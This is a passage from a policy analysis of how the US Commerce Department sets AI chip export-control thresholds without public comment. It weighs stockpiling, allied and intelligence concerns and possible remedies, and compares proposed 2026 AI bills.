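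The evidence on chipmaking equipment is harder to interpret. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch government gave almost six months' notice before restricting some of them:

| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Dutch controls |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 8% | Government announces its plan on 8 March |
| Spring 2023 | 24% | Government publishes the rules on 30 June |
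| Summer 2023 | 46% | Licence requirement starts on 1 September |
| Autumn 2023 | 39% | ASML still ships some restricted machines under licence |
| Early 2024 | 49% | Most of those licences have ended |
| Spring 2024 | 49% | – |
| Summer 2024 | 47% | – |
| Autumn 2024 | 27% | – |

The sales figures alone cannot show how much of the jump from 8% to 46% the announcement caused. The jump looks like stockpiling, but China's share stayed near half for most of the following year, when ASML could no longer ship the most advanced of these machines. ASML said it was catching up on old orders it had been too busy to fill, mostly for less advanced chip production. Chinese factories may also have been buying unrestricted machines in case governments restricted those too, and China was expanding its chip industry anyway.

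Japan went further and asked for public comments on its own equipment controls. It published a draft covering 23 types of equipment on 31 March 2023, took comments for about a month and put the controls into force on 23 July. This is a closer comparison with BIS's chip rules than most, because Chinese factories badly wanted the equipment. Japan evidently considered nearly four months' notice an acceptable risk. However, large machines are harder to stockpile than chips, and the United States had already restricted some of the same technology.

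The risk of stockpiling justifies sudden restrictions on finished chips and memory, because suppliers can ship them in days. It is a weaker reason for skipping comment on equipment with long delivery times, and it hardly applies when BIS relaxes a control, as it did for the H200. Section 1762 exempts all of these rules from the comment requirement.

### Allies, intelligence and the speed of chip development

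BIS often needs allies to adopt matching controls, or Chinese buyers will switch to Dutch or Japanese suppliers. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed on equipment controls in January 2023 without publishing the terms. Publishing a proposed US rule during the talks could have weakened the other two governments' negotiating positions, or exposed them to Chinese retaliation before they were ready to announce anything.

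That is a good reason to keep a negotiation private, but it does not settle whether the public should be able to comment once the governments have agreed, as Japan's comment period shows. Although an agency has less freedom to change the text by then, it can still correct definitions and add exceptions. The argument also has little to do with the 21,000 TPP limit on H200 sales, which applied only to exports from the United States.

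Publishing the reasons for a threshold could also reveal how the government obtained classified evidence. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an intercepted message that a Chinese weapons laboratory needs a particular memory speed. If BIS publicly cited that need as its reason for a threshold, the laboratory might work out that someone was reading its messages. Even a vague explanation could raise the same suspicion if only a few people knew about the requirement.

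Officials can also point out that ordinary rulemaking is slow. In 2009 GAO examined 16 rules from several agencies and found that they had taken about four years on average. Nvidia now releases new data centre chips roughly every year, so a threshold could be out of date before it became law.

But public comment accounts for only a month or two of those four years. Agencies spend most of the time drafting, analysing costs and waiting for other officials to approve the text, and BIS has to do some of this even when it skips public comment. BIS has kept its October 2023 licensing thresholds for more than three years. It may have needed to introduce them quickly, but it has since had plenty of time to reconsider them in public.

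Finally, BIS could argue that most comments would come from companies that want to sell more chips. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, offers some evidence for this concern. The study covered almost 1,700 comments on federal rules and found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not to suit other groups. But this bias is harder to detect when companies lobby in private. If Nvidia submits a public comment asking for a higher threshold, AMD or an independent engineer can at least dispute its calculations.

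### What goes wrong without comment

The clearest drawback of skipping prior comment is that technical mistakes become law. BIS can reply that people will find the same mistakes after publication and that it can correct them in another rule, while the restriction stops dangerous exports. This is persuasive if the correction comes within a few weeks, but no law requires BIS to act that quickly. In October 2022 BIS accidentally widened a control on computer technology, and exporters waited almost 13 months for the correction.

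Critics also argue that outsiders could have predicted some of the workarounds, such as the A800. This argument for prior comment is weaker, because publicly discussing the gaps in the rule could have shown other companies how to use them. BIS also does not always act quickly on good warnings. For example, it was slow to respond to the comment about rented computing power.

Private access is harder to defend. Officials need confidential talks with chipmakers, because only the companies know their production plans and what their next chips can do, but BIS can hold those talks and also ask for public comments. When officials consult only in private, a large company can influence a draft that its smaller competitors don't know exists. The draft can also reach foreign buyers, as it did when BIS discussed the H200 conditions with Nvidia and Nvidia passed the draft to some of the Chinese companies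 that wanted to buy the chips.

The exemption also makes policies easy to reverse. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency subject to the APA must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one. It must explain more if it contradicts its earlier factual findings. BIS did not have to meet this standard when it dropped the presumption of denial for the H200.

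Officials may see the freedom to change export rules quickly as an advantage. They can tighten a control when they learn of a new threat, or offer to relax one in trade talks. But if US rules might change within months, chipmakers find it hard to plan products that take years to design, and allies have less reason to restrict their own companies.

The remaining objection is that outsiders cannot test the thresholds. BIS's best reply is that no exact number is correct, because there is no level of total processing performance (TPP) at which a chip suddenly becomes dangerous. Officials still have to set a threshold, and an elaborate justification could make a rough judgement look more scientific than it is.

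Even a rough judgement can be better or worse. A reader would want to know whether a threshold of 12 million TPP covers ten data centres or 300, and whether doubling it would make much difference to Chinese developers. BIS could publish approximate answers and say that it is unsure of them.

Research on compute thresholds supports this kind of regular testing. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is a useful first filter because it roughly tracks what a model can do and developers can measure it before the model is finished. They do not think regulators should use it alone to decide which models are dangerous. Sara Hooker is more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

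Chip thresholds have a similar weakness to thresholds for AI models, since total processing performance (TPP) does not account for a chip's memory speed. If a measurement only approximates the risk, officials need to keep checking whether it still tracks that risk.

### Secret numbers, secret evidence and unanswered comments

The phrase "national security exemption" can suggest that the government is hiding the thresholds. Mostly it is not. Anyone can look up 4,800 TPP in the control list and calculate whether a chip exceeds it. It helps to separate three kinds of secrecy or silence:

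| What is missing | Example | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|
| The number | Technical limits in an unpublished BIS letter | Companies cannot design products to stay just below it |
| The evidence | Intelligence about how a Chinese laboratory uses chips | Publication could expose a source |
| A duty to answer criticism | Comments on the October 2023 chip rule | Officials can spend their time on other work |

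Keeping a threshold secret is the most serious case, because people may not know how to obey the law. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a traveller challenged an unpublished government policy on showing identification at airports. The Ninth Circuit read the policy in private and upheld it, but the traveller's lawyers never saw it.

BIS would struggle to enforce a secret threshold against everyone. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the government generally cannot hold people to a rule that it should have published in the Federal Register but did not, unless they had "actual and timely notice" of its terms. BIS avoids this problem by privately sending letters to the companies that must comply, though their competitors may still not know the limits.

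BIS can publish a threshold while keeping the evidence behind it secret. A court can examine classified evidence privately, as judges sometimes do when a company challenges a security decision. Many useful explanations don't rely on classified intelligence. In 2022, for example, BIS could have written that it set the threshold slightly below the A100's score of 4,992 because the A100 was the weakest chip it wanted to control. Even without that explanation, Nvidia worked out the threshold's practical effect within about a month.

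Neither kind of secrecy justifies letting BIS ignore comments. If an engineer points out that a formula gives two answers for the same chip, BIS can reply without discussing China's weapons programmes. If the real answer is classified, BIS can write that it considered and rejected the objection for classified reasons. That would not satisfy the engineer, but Congress would know which decisions to ask about in a closed hearing.

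### What scholars and official bodies have recommended

Arthur Bonfield, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argued in *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA* (1972) that the APA's foreign affairs exemption covered many rules for which public comment would do no harm. He also argued that the good cause exception could already deal with emergencies.

His work influenced the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work. In its 1973 Recommendation 73-5, ACUS called the breadth of the exemption "unwarranted" and proposed abolishing the exemption. Agencies could still have skipped comment on matters that an executive order classified as secret, or when they had good cause.

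ACUS was slightly more cautious in a separate statement on reforming the APA, supporting "limiting or eliminating" the exemption as long as Congress kept safeguards for the military and foreign affairs work that needed protection. It still cited Recommendation 73-5, alongside its proposals on other exemptions, when it wrote about procedural rules in the 1990s. Congress never adopted the recommendation, and ACUS has no power to impose it.

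Under ACUS's approach, BIS could probably still have skipped public comment on the October 2022 chip threshold, but less easily on the H200 rule. Recommendation 73-5 alone would not have changed how export rules are made, though, because they already had their own exemption from public comment.

In *National Security Rulemaking* (2014), Robert Knowles distinguished secret rules from rules that agencies publish without disclosing their deliberations and legal reasoning. Most of BIS's chip thresholds resemble the second group. Knowles argued that the APA's exemption had shielded too much security regulation from public scrutiny.

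Adrian Vermeule argued in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that legislators cannot predict every emergency, so administrative law will always contain exceptions and flexible standards that courts apply weakly in a crisis. He called trying to remove them all "hopelessly utopian".

Vermeule's argument is a good reason not to rely too much on courts. Even if Congress restored APA review, judges would probably defer to BIS on most security questions. The argument is less convincing as a defence of an exemption that also covers routine corrections and extended deadlines, because officials can recognise many of these cases without predicting the next emergency.

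### Possible remedies

Congress could require BIS to give a reason for each number. For a chip threshold, BIS might name the main products it covers, describe the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them. It could give any classified details to the congressional committees. This would take some staff time, but officials should already have considered these questions before choosing the threshold.

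BIS could still give a vague justification. Presidents had to justify their supercomputer thresholds in the years around 2000, and GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. Congress could let a court review only whether BIS had given an intelligible reason. If BIS had not, the judge could order it to write one and leave the restriction in force meanwhile. Federal courts already send some rules back to agencies without cancelling them.

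Congress could set a deadline for BIS to answer comments, such as six months from the end of the comment period. BIS took about nine months to answer the 43 comments on its October 2022 rule, so it would have to work faster or answer only the most important objections. The experts who answer comments may also be needed for licence applications, which already take a long time, so Congress might have to pay for more staff.

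ACUS recommended in 1995 that agencies using interim final rules should answer significant criticism after issuing them. The Defense Production Act already requires written responses for some security regulations. These examples suggest that agencies can answer comments while doing security work, though neither shows how quickly BIS could do it.

Interim rules could also be given an expiry date. When the Treasury issues a temporary tax regulation, the tax code requires it to publish the regulation as a proposal at the same time, and the temporary version expires after three years. Under the same limit, BIS would have had to replace or confirm its October 2022 thresholds by October 2025.

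An expiry date puts pressure on an agency, but a missed deadline could be dangerous. If a chip control lapsed for even a week, suppliers might ship thousands of chips before BIS restored it. Companies could also flood BIS with comments to try to cause a lapse. Congress could reduce the risk by allowing short extensions if BIS explained the delay to the committees, though BIS might then treat extensions as routine.

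BIS could also show drafts to outside reviewers with security clearances. Its advisory committees already do some of this, but many of their members work for companies with an interest in the result. Congress created a more independent model for the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance. Since 2015 that court has kept a list of cleared outsiders whom it can appoint to present arguments on important legal questions.

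A similar panel for chip thresholds could include engineers from universities or national laboratories. One member could look for a chip design that gets around the proposed limit. But the pool of qualified people without ties to chipmakers is probably small, and security clearances take time. The public would also have to trust advice that it could not read, unless the panel published an unclassified summary.

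BIS could instead hold a short confidential consultation with a wider range of companies. Two weeks might be enough to find contradictory definitions or an impossible testing requirement. Even this delay has a drawback, since two weeks of normal sales in the H20 case would have been worth about $1.2 billion. A leak could also give some buyers an advantage over others. If BIS used this method, it should at least publish a list of the consulted companies after the rule came out.

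For a new restriction on chips, the tax code's approach seems better than any form of advance notice. BIS could put the restriction into effect on publication, so buyers would have no time to stockpile, and propose the same text as a permanent rule with a deadline for answering comments. Mistakes in the first version would still affect companies, but only for a limited period. BIS could use an ordinary proposal to relax a control, since a delay would not let restricted chips through.

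### How the 2026 AI bills would set thresholds

Congress is considering how the Commerce Department should regulate AI models inside the United States. These proposals are separate from BIS's export controls, but some would also give officials power over technical thresholds. ECRA's exemption would not automatically apply to them, because it covers only functions carried out under ECRA. Unless Congress wrote a new exemption, general rules under these bills would normally be subject to public comment and court review.

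| Proposal | Who would set the main limits | Public comment and court review |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Congress sets the compute threshold; a Commerce official can raise it | Comment required under the APA; ordinary review presumably available |
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce regulator licenses advanced models | The APA would apply to general rules unless Congress provided otherwise |
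| SAFE AI Act | Commerce sets safety standards and can limit growth in capabilities or inputs | The APA would apply to general rules unless Congress provided otherwise |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress defines the level of harm; Commerce sets no safety standards | Few standards to comment on; a court decides whether to block a model |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for changing a threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists co-sponsors from both parties. The bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI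 development.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation. The official would have to aim to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risks. The official would also review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision and its basis, even if nothing changed. An increase could not take effect until 180 days after the final regulation.

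BIS has no comparable duty to review its chip thresholds or publish its reasons for keeping them. The long delay also makes sense here because raising a threshold relaxes the law and gives developers nothing to stockpile.

The bill would never let the official lower a threshold, even though it requires the official to consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. Those improvements let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, which would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold. DeepSeek's R1 needed roughly a thirtieth of 10^26 operations, so a dangerous future model could fall below the limit, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

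The comment requirement may also have a gap, because the bill requires every regulation to follow section 553 of the APA, which contains both the foreign affairs exemption and the good cause exception. A future official might argue that a rule about AI competition with China involves foreign affairs. The sponsors clearly expected a comment process, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". A judge would probably be sceptical of applying the exemption to rules about American developers. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the foreign affairs exemption does not apply.

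The July text also shows how publishing a draft helps. It refers to the compute threshold as "subsection (l)" of the definitions, but the definitions have numbers instead of letters. Anyone reading the bill can report the mistake before it becomes law.

Some decisions under the Act would not go through public comment. According to *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's models, including models used only inside the company. Such an order would address a particular danger and would not need to change the general threshold.

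Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The public could normally comment on a general rule about which models needed approval, but decisions on individual models would be more like BIS's export licences. Even with a published compute threshold, developers could therefore be unsure how officials would treat a model above it.

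The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block their release. In a press release, Jacobs's office promises both strong oversight and due process (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

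As Hashim and colleagues explain, the bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require limits on how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and on the "inputs" to AI development, which might include computing power. A single published limit for all developers would look like an ordinary regulation, but if the center privately agreed on a different limit with each company, outsiders might not know the numbers, as with some of BIS's letters.

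Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force, while the Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. Hashim says this delay is too long for such a fast-moving technology. But the delay would give officials time to consult on general standards while they kept the power to stop an urgent danger.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill takes almost the opposite approach from ECRA. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*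 (2026) emphasised other parts of the draft, including testing, transparency and independent evaluation.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking the model but not the harm from failing to block it. Hashim himself criticises the draft because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe.

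This would protect developers from an arbitrary threshold, but it would also stop officials from updating the standards as they learned more. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other concerns.

None of the four proposals appears to repeal section 1762. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to take comments before raising the 10^26 threshold for American developers. It could still change the 12 million TPP threshold for foreign data centres immediately, without taking comments.
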